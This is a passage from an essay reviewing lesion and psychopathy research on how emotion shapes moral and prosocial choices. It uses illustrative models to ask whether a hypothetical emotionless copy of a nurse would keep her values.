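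It is uncertain how much of the instability comes from losing affect, because the researchers selected patients by the location of their damage, not by any loss of feeling. Yu and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also makes choices more variable. They suggest that the vmPFC may help people repeat earlier choices by remembering them. If so, a copy with the nurse's memory intact might stay fairly consistent without feeling anything.

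### How noise changes answers without changing the ranking

A small calculation shows how unreliable a person can become while their values stay put. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any patient. Suppose the nurse values one option more than another by an amount d, and that random noise of size σ disturbs each comparison. She picks the better option with probability

P = Φ(d/σ)

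where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The noise σ does the same job as T in the earlier softmax rule. Set d = 1 throughout.

| Noise σ | Picks the better option | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 62% |

The last column, P² + (1 − P)², is the chance of picking the same option twice, whether it is the better or the worse one. With the higher noise, the nurse contradicts herself on nearly four in ten questions, but d has not changed and she still prefers the same option.

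Tripling the noise is much more drastic than anything Yu and colleagues measured, since the patients in their model had only about a third more noise than healthy people. Their noise isn't on quite the same scale as σ, but if σ rose by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67, the nurse would still give the same answer twice 88% of the time. Messimeris and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that the inconsistency is small, that some studies don't find it at all, and that patients can still make decisions readily.

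Fellows wondered whether a choice is a person's own if they cannot reliably represent what things are worth to them. She thought a broadly coherent set of preferences was part of what gives people a sense of self, and that these patients might have an impaired "self" more than impaired "control". Yu's later results reduce this worry, because the patients' choices do follow from their preferences. But nobody recorded those preferences before the injury, so a patient may now rank chocolate bars coherently but differently from how they did before.

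### Working for someone else

The nurse's family would presumably care more about whether the copy would still go to some trouble for other people than about her taste in chocolate. Studies of generosity after vmPFC damage have mostly used games with money. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients gave less to strangers, even to strangers who were suffering, and returned less to people who had trusted them with an investment. In another study, though, patients were more willing than others to contribute to a shared fund. These games are also hard to interpret because players lose whatever they give away, so a patient who gives less might care less about the stranger or more about the money.

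Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, avoided this by having participants choose whether to exert physical effort for a reward. They tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, a large group for such a rare injury, along with 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as they could. On each trial, they could then rest for one credit or squeeze at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The credits were worth real money, which went to the participant on half the trials and to an anonymous stranger they had met briefly at the start on the other half.

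People with vmPFC damage worked as willingly for themselves as the other groups and earned about as much. They chose to work for the stranger less often, earning the stranger 27% fewer credits than healthy people did and 24% fewer than people with damage elsewhere. The groups had similar levels of apathy, so a general lack of drive probably doesn't explain the difference.

The patients also put less effort into helping after they had agreed to it. Once they accepted an offer, they reached the required force 95% of the time when the money was for themselves and 87% of the time when it was for the stranger. Healthy people managed about 97% for both. The patients were clearly strong enough, so on some trials they agreed to help and then fell short of the required force. A copy with this problem would do better on a test of its judgments than its actions would justify.

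The patients who kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it show a similar gap between judgment and action, in a choice that involves nobody else. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions* reports that these patients still rated the food the way healthy people did. They could say how much they now valued it, but this didn't guide their choices.

### A changed weight

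Lockwood and colleagues fitted a model of choice much like the one for effort and pay described earlier, except that the cost rises with the square of the effort:

value = R − K × E²

R is now in credits, and K is again the weight on effort. Each person has one K for working for their own rewards and another for working for the stranger's. People with vmPFC damage had about the same K as people with damage elsewhere when working for themselves, but roughly twice the K when working for the stranger.

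For example, if someone's K for the stranger is 0.2, an offer of six credits at effort level 4 is worth 6 − 0.2 × 16 = 2.8, which is more than the one credit for resting. If K doubles to 0.4, the same offer is worth −0.4, so the person rests. They understand the offer as well as before and may be just as consistent about it, but they give the stranger's gain less weight against their own effort.

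Everyone in the experiment favoured themselves to some degree, including the healthy people, so the injury strengthened an ordinary bias, though not in every patient. Lockwood and colleagues compared the exact location of each person's damage with their choices. Damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC was associated with working less for the stranger and more for oneself. Damage further to the side was associated with the reverse, but only in comparison with other vmPFC patients, so this doesn't show that injury there makes people more generous than they used to be. Still, the weights that patients give themselves and others can evidently shift in different directions even when the diagnosis is the same, and a group average hides this.

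The patients may understand what would benefit someone and still not give it much weight. They might instead have helped less because they had trouble understanding other people. Their difficulty with nonverbal expression came up earlier, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) reviews more evidence of it. In Lockwood's task, however, the stranger's reward was a number on a screen, so participants had no face to misread. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (2026) also reports that people with damage to the wider medial frontal region could still reason about what an opponent was thinking, although they took longer to decide.

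They also seem to learn less well what benefits someone. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025), 28 people with vmPFC damage learned by trial and error which choices won points for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Compared with both control groups, they were less accurate when the points went to another person than when the points went to nobody, and they learned less from outcomes that were better than expected. Patients in an earlier study that Fellows describes, which involved no other person, had almost the opposite problem. They learned normally from being told they were right but poorly from being told they were wrong. A copy with a similar fault might start with the nurse's knowledge of what her patients liked but be slow to learn what new ones liked.

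### What asking again could repair

Noise can look like a change in values, as with the random answers to sacrificial dilemmas described earlier. Suppose a patient person chooses a larger, later reward over a smaller, immediate one 90% of the time. Under the formula above, doubling the noise would lower that to 74%, making the person seem less patient. It would raise the rate for someone who chose the later reward 10% of the time to 26%, making them seem more patient. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that extra variability may help explain why studies disagree about whether vmPFC damage makes people discount the future. The location of the damage may also matter. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) found in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* that damage to the upper and lower parts of the medial frontal lobe affected such choices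 differently.

The evidence so far suggests that one group of patients made noisier choices, while another weighed their options differently. Yu's patients answered less consistently, whereas Lockwood and colleagues found no evidence that their patients chose less consistently than other people. The tasks may explain the difference. Yu's participants had to work out how much they liked things that were nearly equal in appeal, so a little noise could change many answers. Lockwood's participants could see the effort and reward on the screen.

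If a copy's only fault is noise, its operators could ask each question several times and take the majority answer. In the illustration with σ = 1.5, a single answer matches the nurse's ranking 75% of the time, the majority of five answers 89%, and the majority of fifteen 98%. Repeated asking is much easier with software than with a patient, who may act on his first answer and sign away his savings. It works less well when two options are nearly equal, but a mistake then matters little.

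The errors also have to be independent. If the copy's judgment drifts over a day, as a person's does with mood, fifteen answers collected within a minute may all contain the same mistake. The errors also aren't independent if the copy remembers its first answer and repeats it, in which case its answers would look perfectly stable but might all be wrong.

Repetition doesn't correct a change in how the copy weighs outcomes. If the copy gives too little weight to what other people gain, its fifteen answers will agree more closely on the wrong decision, and its operators may trust it more as a result. Repetition also wouldn't help a copy that agrees to do something and then makes a half-hearted attempt.

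To correct the weights, the operators would need evidence of the original ones, such as records of the nurse's own choices or testimony from people she helped. A standard correction based on the average patient wouldn't be safe, because it would push some people's weights further from their originals.

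## Moral dilemmas after damage to the frontal lobe or amygdala

When a patient in Lockwood's experiment gave too little weight to a stranger, the stranger lost a few credits, whereas in a typical sacrificial dilemma somebody dies whichever answer the patient gives. People will approve of the harm more often if they care less about the victim, or if they care more about the people it would save. The nurse's family would feel very differently about these two changes, but a copy of her with either one would give the same answer to the trolley problem.

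### Fifty stories

Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 short stories to their six patients with vmPFC damage, to 12 healthy people, and to 12 people whose brain damage had spared the regions thought to be important for emotion. Each story ended with a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?", and participants pressed a button for yes or no.

| Stories | Example | Answers of the vmPFC patients |
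|---|---|---|
| 18 non-moral | turn a harvester towards the bigger crop of turnips | normal |
| 11 impersonal (indirect or milder harm) | keep the cash from a lost wallet | normal |
| 8 personal, low-conflict | leave a bleeding hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats | normal: they rejected every one |
| 13 personal, high-conflict | shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of the submarine's crew have enough oxygen | more approval of the harm |

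On the high-conflict stories, the patients' odds of approving were 4.70 times those of healthy people and 5.38 times those of people with other brain damage. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a ratio of 4.70 corresponds to approving 71% of the time rather than 34%. The difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance, but the patients approved more often than healthy people in all 13 stories.

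Random answering can't explain this, because none of the patients ever approved of abandoning the hiker.

### Rules for easy cases, feeling for hard ones

The patients still knew ordinary moral rules, including "don't hurt people" and "save as many as you can", and Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on these. In the hiker story, the rules agree, because leaving him benefits only the owner of the seats. In the submarine story, the rules conflict. Healthy people also feel an aversion to shooting the sailor, which often decides their answer, whereas the patients feel little aversion and tend to choose the option that saves more people.

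Healthy people rated the two kinds of personal story as about equally emotional. So the patients went wrong only where the rules gave no clear answer, not in every emotional story. If the nurse's copy had the same fault, it would agree with her on everything she thought obvious, and a company that tested it with easy questions would find nothing wrong.

However, the patients know both explicit rules, so this explanation leaves it unclear why they would usually follow the rule about numbers over the rule against killing once the feeling has gone. The explanation also depends on having learned the rules, and someone injured in early childhood might have less learning to rely on.

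An Italian group independently found much the same thing. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept personal moral violations, but answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas normally.

Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) also measured skin conductance in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*. Healthy people showed a response before they approved of a personal violation, but the patients did not. As with the gambling task, one injury could have caused both the missing response and the unusual answers. But brain damage can't explain why healthy people with stronger responses approved less often.

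### Why better arithmetic is an unlikely explanation

Several findings make it unlikely that the patients had simply become better at counting lives because no feelings distracted them. For example, Ciaramelli's patients accepted personal violations faster than healthy people did, but weighing harms and benefits more carefully would presumably have slowed them down.

Thomas, Croft and Tranel reported in *Harming kin to save strangers* (2011) that patients with vmPFC damage were also unusually willing to harm a relative to save a group of strangers. A healthy person who refuses to harm her brother to save five strangers still knows that five lives are more than one. She refuses because he is her brother, and a model of her thinking that gave this no weight would have lost one of her values, even if it counted the lives correctly.

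Failed attempts at harm provide even better evidence, because judging them doesn't involve weighing some lives against others. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) tested nine patients with this damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people. Each participant read 24 everyday stories and rated what someone had done from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The stories varied in whether the person meant harm and whether the harm happened. For example, a woman might put sugar in her friend's coffee thinking it was poison, or poison thinking it was sugar.

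The patients judged failed attempts, including attempted murder, more leniently than both other groups did, but rated everything else normally. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents that hurt someone. Healthy adults and young children usually do the opposite.

The patients understood what people intended, since they judged an accidental poisoning less harshly than a deliberate one. They took harmless intentions into account but gave too little weight to harmful intentions when no harm resulted. Young and colleagues suggest that the patients respond emotionally to harm in front of them but not to harm they have to infer, such as the harm the woman with the coffee intended. This explanation fits earlier work on such patients, but the researchers did not measure the patients' emotions during this task. The deficit may also extend to accidental harm, because *Comparing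 and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), a review of lesion studies, describes abnormal judgments of such cases.

Concern for consequences would not make anyone lenient towards the woman who tried to poison her friend. People who put what they think is poison in a friend's coffee usually kill the friend, and someone who fails because she picked the wrong jar may try again. The patients judged the woman by what had happened, which predicts consequences less well than what she was trying to do.

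### Separating concern for consequences from respect for norms

The usual dilemmas can't distinguish between these explanations, because a yes could reflect more concern for the five, less reluctance to kill the one, or a greater readiness to act. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues designed the CNI model to separate them, and *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews the results. The model has three parameters, each between 0 and 1, which measure sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

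Researchers change the facts of a story and see which changes alter people's answers. In one story, the director of a hospital can give a foreign student a drug that will stop her from spreading a virus but will also kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it causes stomach cramps. For each virus, there is also a version in which the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Someone who cares only about consequences will change their answer with the severity of the virus, and someone who cares only about norms will refuse to kill her and agree to save her regardless of the virus. Someone who always prefers to do nothing will say no in all four versions.

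The model is easiest to follow as a series of steps, although Gawronski and Ng stress that it describes only patterns of answers, not what happens in the mind.

1. With probability C, the person goes by the overall consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm, refusing to kill and agreeing to rescue.
3. Otherwise, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

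The probability of approving a harm that does more good than damage is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If the harm does more damage than good, people who go by consequences refuse it too, so the first C drops out:

(1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose the nurse has C = 0.3, N = 0.6 and I = 0.5. She approves of a beneficial harm with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. The table compares her with two hypothetical copies, one who gives less weight to norms (N = 0.2) and one who gives more weight to consequences (C = 0.475). The last column is for a rescue that is also best overall, where the probability of acting is C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

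| | Approves a harm that does more good than damage | Approves a harm that does more damage than good | Carries out a rescue that is best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 44% | 14% | 86% |
| Copy with weaker norms | 58% | 28% | 72% |
| Copy with more attention to consequences | 58% | 10.5% | 89.5% |

A standard set of sacrificial dilemmas covers only the first column of figures, where the two copies look identical, so the usual kind of study would count both as "more utilitarian". In the other two columns, they differ from the nurse in opposite directions. Only the copy that attends more to consequences does more good. The copy with weaker norms approves of pointless harm twice as often as she does and is less likely to save someone even when there is no reason not to.

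The low-conflict stories in Koenigs's study probably don't show which of them patients with vmPFC damage resemble. The stories are a little like the middle column, since leaving the hiker does more damage than good, and the patients rejected them all. But healthy people almost always rejected them too, so the stories were probably too extreme to reveal a moderate weakening of norms.

The direct test would be to give patients the CNI stories. Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies with 16,532 participants, but they list no samples of people with brain lesions. The nearest evidence comes from other groups. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* found that people with internet addiction approved of more sacrifices than a comparison group because they were less sensitive to norms, not because they cared more about consequences. In four studies of American online workers, people with more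 empathic concern were more sensitive to norms, but not reliably more or less sensitive to consequences. Since the patients with vmPFC damage had lost most of their empathy, lower sensitivity to norms seems the likelier explanation of their answers, but this is an inference from people with intact brains.

### Damage to the amygdala has the opposite effect

*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) reports that people with damage to part of the amygdala were less utilitarian than healthy people, which is evidence that losing emotion doesn't always make people more utilitarian. The researchers tested five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had left calcium deposits in the basolateral amygdala on both sides of their brains but spared the rest of the amygdala. They translated Koenigs's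 50 stories into Afrikaans and compared the patients with 11 healthy people from the same region, matched for age, IQ, income and religion.

In dilemmas about sacrificing a life, the patients approved of the sacrifice 61 percentage points less often than the healthy group, and every patient approved less often than every healthy person. All 11 healthy people, but none of the patients, would have flipped the switch to divert the trolley. Ten of the 11 healthy people approved of a vaccine test that would kill one person and save millions, but none of the patients did. The patients gave normal answers to the non-moral stories and to moral stories in which nobody's life was at stake.

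They also understood what they were choosing. In interviews afterwards about the trolley dilemma, four of the five said they could not make the sacrifice because it was too upsetting or painful (it "hurts too much"). The fifth could not explain her decision but said it felt like the best thing to do.

Van Honk and colleagues explain the finding by distinguishing two ways of valuing an action. One relies on habit, so pushing someone feels bad because pushing people has gone badly before. The other predicts the action's outcome and values that. Experiments on rodents suggest that the basolateral amygdala assigns value to outcomes. On this account, patients without a working basolateral amygdala still felt how bad it was to kill one person but were not moved by the prospect of saving five, or a million.

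The effect of removing emotion therefore depends on which part is removed. Damage to the vmPFC seems to weaken the aversion to harming the victim, while damage to the basolateral amygdala seems to reduce the weight patients give to the lives saved. The amygdala patients still had the unpleasant feeling. An engineer who deleted a "value signal" from the nurse's copy but left its distress intact might get an adviser that refused every trade-off involving hurting anyone.

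The group had only five people, and because the disorder is genetic, their damage may have begun before they had finished learning their values. Evidence about how they treat others is also mixed. In an earlier experiment with money, they invested twice as much in strangers as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return. Van Honk and colleagues speculate that these people don't routinely separate their own interests from other people's. But *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that generosity drops more steeply with social distance in people with this damage, which suggests that they do care who benefits. Differences in empathy did not explain the result.

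### A similar change without any loss of feeling

Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember and to picture scenes, can also change moral verdicts. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 stories to five men with this damage. The patients approved of 34% of the high-conflict harms, compared with 65% for 11 healthy men, and had stronger skin responses. They said they went by gut feeling and mostly didn't picture these stories in any special detail, whereas the healthy men commonly imagined the high-conflict scenes vividly and thought about the future benefits.

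McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients had trouble imagining the people they could save, so nothing offset their horror at the killing. The evidence on hippocampal damage is inconsistent, since van Honk and colleagues cite another study in which most patients with such damage gave normal answers and a few gave more utilitarian ones. But if McCormick and colleagues are right, a copy with all of the nurse's emotions could still misjudge her hardest cases because it imagined them poorly, so an unusual verdict alone isn't evidence of missing emotion.

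### Small groups and imaginary deaths

The main studies of patients with vmPFC damage tested six, seven and nine people. Five of Young's nine patients had already taken part in Koenigs's study, so the two results are not fully independent.

More worryingly, Koenigs's patients in Iowa would have looked nearly normal if he had compared them with McCormick's healthy men in London. The patients approved of 70.5% of the high-conflict harms on average, and the London men approved of 65% of the same harms, described in almost exactly the same words. The patients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Differences in nationality or sex may explain why the London group approved so often, and Koenigs's two comparison groups did agree closely with each other. Still, the normal answer evidently depends a lot on whom researchers ask, and nobody had asked these patients before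 they were ill.

Some studies have tested larger groups, but with less localized injuries. Martins, Faísca and colleagues (2012), in *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury*, tested 29 people with head injuries and 41 healthy people on 22 dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists their result among ten in which patients with frontal injuries or frontal dementia approved of more high-conflict harms. These results support the direction of the change fairly well, but not its size in any one person.

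Researchers also know little about whether the patients' answers are stable. Koenigs and colleagues presented each story only once. Healthy people's individual scores for C and N changed little over a month (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), so a change in a copy's scores would reflect more than ordinary variation. But if a patient's moral answers varied as much as the choices Yu's patients made between chocolate bars, the patient might say yes to the submarine story one day and no on another.

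The dilemmas in these studies are hypothetical, and what people say about them may differ from what they would do. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Koenigs studied "moral judgements" but asked people "Would you…?", which requires them to predict their own behaviour. According to Gawronski and Ng, people are less sensitive to norms, and more inclined to do nothing, when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. In an ordinary trolley problem, these two differences cancel out, so a researcher would see no effect of the wording. The patient EVR could describe sensible choices and then fail to make them, which is a reason not to trust such predictions from patients.

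### Angrier about unfair offers

Patients with vmPFC damage can seem quite emotional when real money is at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Someone offered £2 out of £10 would gain by accepting, but many people refuse out of resentment. In a separate study, Koenigs and Tranel found that patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did.

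A person who felt no emotion and only calculated the payoff would take the £2. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the two tasks bring out different effects of the damage. The dilemmas call for compassion, which the patients have largely lost, whereas a low offer is a personal insult that provokes anger, which they control poorly.

This is plausible, and families describe such patients as both unfeeling and irritable. But it could be made to fit any result, because researchers can cite blunted emotion whenever the patients seem cold and uncontrolled emotion whenever they don't. To test it, they would need to predict which emotion a new task will provoke. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't account for both results. It points out that the dilemmas had no consequences for the patients, whereas the game cost them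 money.

Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, think the two results together count against both Greene's dual-process theory and general emotional blunting. In their view, the patients have specifically lost motives that lead people to help others. That would fit Lockwood's later finding that patients worked less for a stranger but just as hard for themselves. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, instead consider the possibility that the region's role in moral judgment includes regulating emotion. The evidence doesn't yet settle the question.

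This combination should concern anyone planning to turn down only some of a copy's emotions. If builders removed guilt and sympathy because they are painful, but kept anger because it protects the copy from exploitation, the copy could resemble these patients. It would be more willing than the nurse to sacrifice other people and to punish anyone who slighted it.

### Could losing the feeling correct a bias?

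A utilitarian might call the patients' unusual verdicts improvements, though this section has so far treated them as failures. Pushing the man off the footbridge saves as many people as flipping the switch. If it seems worse only because it involves shoving someone, that feeling is arguably a bias, and removing it improves judgment. According to *Cold or calculating?* (2013), utilitarians see themselves as feeling as much as anyone but examining their gut reactions critically before acting on them. The paper's brain-imaging results suggest otherwise, linking unpopular utilitarian judgments to a weaker aversion to harming people.

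The argument has some force, because people distrust some of their own moral reactions on reflection. A nurse may know that she is kinder to patients who look like her son, and wish she weren't. If a copy of her lost only that reaction, she could reasonably say its judgments were closer to her values than her own were.

If the patients' verdicts were a correction of this kind, the patients should approve of more harms that do good overall, but not of more that do damage overall. In the CNI model, sensitivity to consequences (C) would rise and sensitivity to moral norms (N) would not change. Nobody appears to have tested this in patients with vmPFC damage. The patients should also show at least as much concern for strangers in other situations as people without the damage do, since utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare, but Lockwood's patients showed less. The leniency of patients with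 vmPFC damage towards failed murderers is equally hard to defend as a correction, because hardly any moral theory treats the failure of a poisoning as a reason to approve of the attempt.

There is also only weak evidence that careful thought moves healthy people towards the patients' answers, as it should if feeling is what leads them astray. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies of reflection and found that it went with slightly more sensitivity to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) reports that people who thought about reasons for their choices followed norms more than people who answered intuitively, but didn't reliably attend more to consequences. Some of the people who gave reasons may have been finding excuses for what they already felt, as Haidt would expect. Still, the results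 give little support to the idea that the rule against killing is just a gut reaction that thinking removes.

The most useful evidence would include the nurse's own account, given beforehand, of which of her reactions she regards as mistakes. Researchers could then remove the emotion and see whether her verdicts changed only where she had wanted them to. If she had said that she was too squeamish about physical contact, for example, more approval in the footbridge case would count in the copy's favour. Willingness to sacrifice her brother would count against it if she had said that family comes first. Brain injuries almost never allow such a comparison because they come without warning, but researchers can test the same person with and without a drug that dampens emotion.

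## Early brain damage and psychopathy

EVR had ordinary emotions for 35 years before his surgery, and afterwards he could still state the norms he had learned in that time. Studying people whose emotions were abnormal from the start can help show whether anyone can learn those norms without normal emotion. Researchers can't compare these people with an earlier self, so they compare them with their siblings, with patients injured later in life, and with the general population.

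### Two people injured before sixteen months

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain as babies. The first, a 20-year-old woman, had been hit by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, and nobody noticed anything wrong until she was three, when scolding and physical punishment had little effect on her. By 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole from her family, shoplifted, lied constantly and had no friends. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs.

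The second patient was a 23-year-old man who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. As a child he was listless, with an occasional explosive temper. After leaving school he ran up large debts, committed badly planned thefts, sometimes assaulted people, and neglected his child. Neither patient showed guilt.

Upbringing is an unlikely explanation. Both patients grew up in stable homes with educated parents who gave them a lot of time, and their siblings turned out well. Both had normal intelligence. In the Iowa Gambling Task, they kept choosing from the bad decks and showed no skin response before doing so, just like patients injured as adults.

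But when Anderson's team asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, the two patients thought mainly about whether he would be punished. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called this kind of moral reasoning preconventional. It is typical of ten-year-olds, and most people outgrow it early in adolescence. On the same problem, EVR reasoned at or above the level of most adults. The two patients also came up with few ways to settle everyday disputes, such as which television channel to watch.

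Anderson's team suggested that the injuries had disrupted the system through which children learn how to behave from reward and punishment, so the patients may never have acquired the knowledge that EVR kept. In the simple model of choice, the weights would be learned through affect. But the study had only two patients, and Kohlberg's test measures the reasons people give rather than the rules they know. Both patients also made childlike attempts to cover up what they had done, so they evidently knew that other people would object, even if the harm to the victim didn't much bother them.

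### Harming others for one's own benefit

A later experiment found a more specific difference between early and late damage. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues gave 50 stories to people who had suffered vmPFC damage at 16 or younger, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014). Some stories were high-conflict dilemmas, such as smothering a crying baby to save a group of people. Others involved a purely selfish act, such as harming an annoying boss. A third kind involved a mild wrong that helped others, such as lying to protect people from injury.

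The early-onset patients approved of the selfish acts more often than any comparison group, including people with early damage elsewhere in the brain. Those injured before age five approved most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Healthy people and people injured as adults rarely approved.

| | Damage in adulthood | Damage in childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the stolen drug | conventional or above (EVR) | mainly about punishment (Anderson's two patients) |
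| Harming someone for selfish reasons | rejected, as healthy people do | approved more often |
| Harming one person to save several | approved more often | approved more often |
| Iowa Gambling Task | kept choosing the bad decks | kept choosing the bad decks |
| Who suffers from their conduct | mostly themselves | often other people |

The early-onset patients' answers more likely differed from those of patients injured as adults because the two groups had learned different things than because the early-onset patients were more candid. Candor could matter, since plenty of healthy people would cheat on their taxes and deny it to a researcher, and someone who feels no embarrassment has less reason to lie. But patients injured as adults have also lost most of their embarrassment and guilt, and they still rejected the selfish acts.

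The early-onset patients approved of nearly all the mild wrongs that helped somebody, so they had learned to value other people's welfare to some extent. Taber-Thomas concluded that they have trouble weighing that welfare against their own interests. Lockwood's patients, who worked less for a stranger than for themselves, had a similar but milder problem. Adults who lose vmPFC function seem to retain the lesson that one doesn't hurt people for personal gain, but children who lose it may not learn that lesson properly.

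### A boy who knew why punching is wrong

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a 14-year-old born with malformed tissue in his left vmPFC. His five siblings behaved well, but he started stealing, lying and flying into rages at age six. When his parents punished him, he did the same thing again the next day.

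At 11 he spent a week in a psychiatric hospital after talking about suicide. The staff came to suspect he was bargaining for a mobile phone and an electric scooter, and months later he said he had never meant to harm himself. Soon after he left hospital, his father had to restrain him for fear that he would hurt a sibling. The next day he crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His father was most disturbed that the boy did it "in cold blood, without any emotion".

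B.W. took two tests of moral understanding and did poorly on only one. On Kohlberg's test he reasoned at the preconventional level, like Anderson's patients. On the other, he compared moral wrongs with breaches of convention and answered as his siblings did. He rated moral wrongs as worse, especially those that caused physical pain, and gave the pain as his reason for not punching someone in the face, though his reason for not breaking a swing was that he might get detention. So he knew that hurting people is worse than breaking a school rule, and why. He would get at least a partial pass on the knowledge test, but he failed badly on action.

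His case is also more complicated than the scans suggested. Surgeons who operated on him for epilepsy found abnormal cells in his left amygdala too, and he had taken several psychiatric and epilepsy drugs. Boes and colleagues still think the vmPFC was probably involved, partly because many people with this kind of epilepsy have abnormal tissue near the amygdala but few behave so extremely.

Boes and colleagues compare B.W. with two adults who had damage of similar size and location but few or no problems in daily life. They offer two explanations. The adults may have been able to rely on what they learned while the region still worked. Or other parts of the brain may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally, so an early injury disrupts their development too. Only the first explanation is about learning values. Training an artificial mind from scratch without affect would reproduce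 the missing learning but not necessarily the faulty development, and we can't tell from the early-onset cases how much of the harm came from each.

### Moral rules and mere conventions

Researchers can study many more people with psychopathy than people with early brain damage. Most people with psychopathy have no visible brain injury, and any emotional abnormalities usually date from childhood. If normal emotion is necessary for learning right from wrong, they should have trouble telling the two apart.

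The best-known evidence that they do comes from the kind of task B.W. passed. Levy (2014) explains the logic of the task in *Psychopaths and blame*. Some acts are wrong only because an authority forbids them. Children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that the teacher's permission makes it fine to pull someone's hair. The wrongness of hair-pulling is therefore "authority-independent", and recognising this is supposed to show that a child understands morality as more than a list of rules.

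In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They tended to treat a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, like a moral wrong, such as hitting a waiter, and said that neither was acceptable whoever allowed it. The usual explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason in itself. But in that case they should have accepted both acts once the restaurant's manager permitted them. As Levy notes, the sample was also small. Offenders also have a motive to condemn everything if they think a strict answer will make them look reformed.

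Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make such strategic answers harder. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' performance, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ, which is unrelated to psychopathy. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Because their test was larger and harder to answer strategically, Blair's finding no longer provides much support for the claim that morality can't be learned without empathy.

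### Fourteen offenders and 4,376 volunteers

Even if psychopathic people know the rules, they may apply them differently. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 sacrificial and other moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. The dilemmas came from the set that Koenigs had used with his patients. A clinician scored psychopathy on the Hare checklist, which draws on interviews and criminal records. During a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, so the psychopathic offenders' emotional responses were probably flatter.

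The three groups' verdicts did not differ significantly. All of them accepted indirect harms more readily than hands-on ones. Cima and colleagues concluded that normal emotional processing isn't necessary for this kind of judgment, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about it.

The evidence does not firmly support either half of that conclusion. A comparison of 14 people with 35 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopathic group approved of the harm more often in eight of the 11 dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and in four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. That they "don't care" is an inference, since the experiment measured what the men said about dilemmas, not what they wanted or did.

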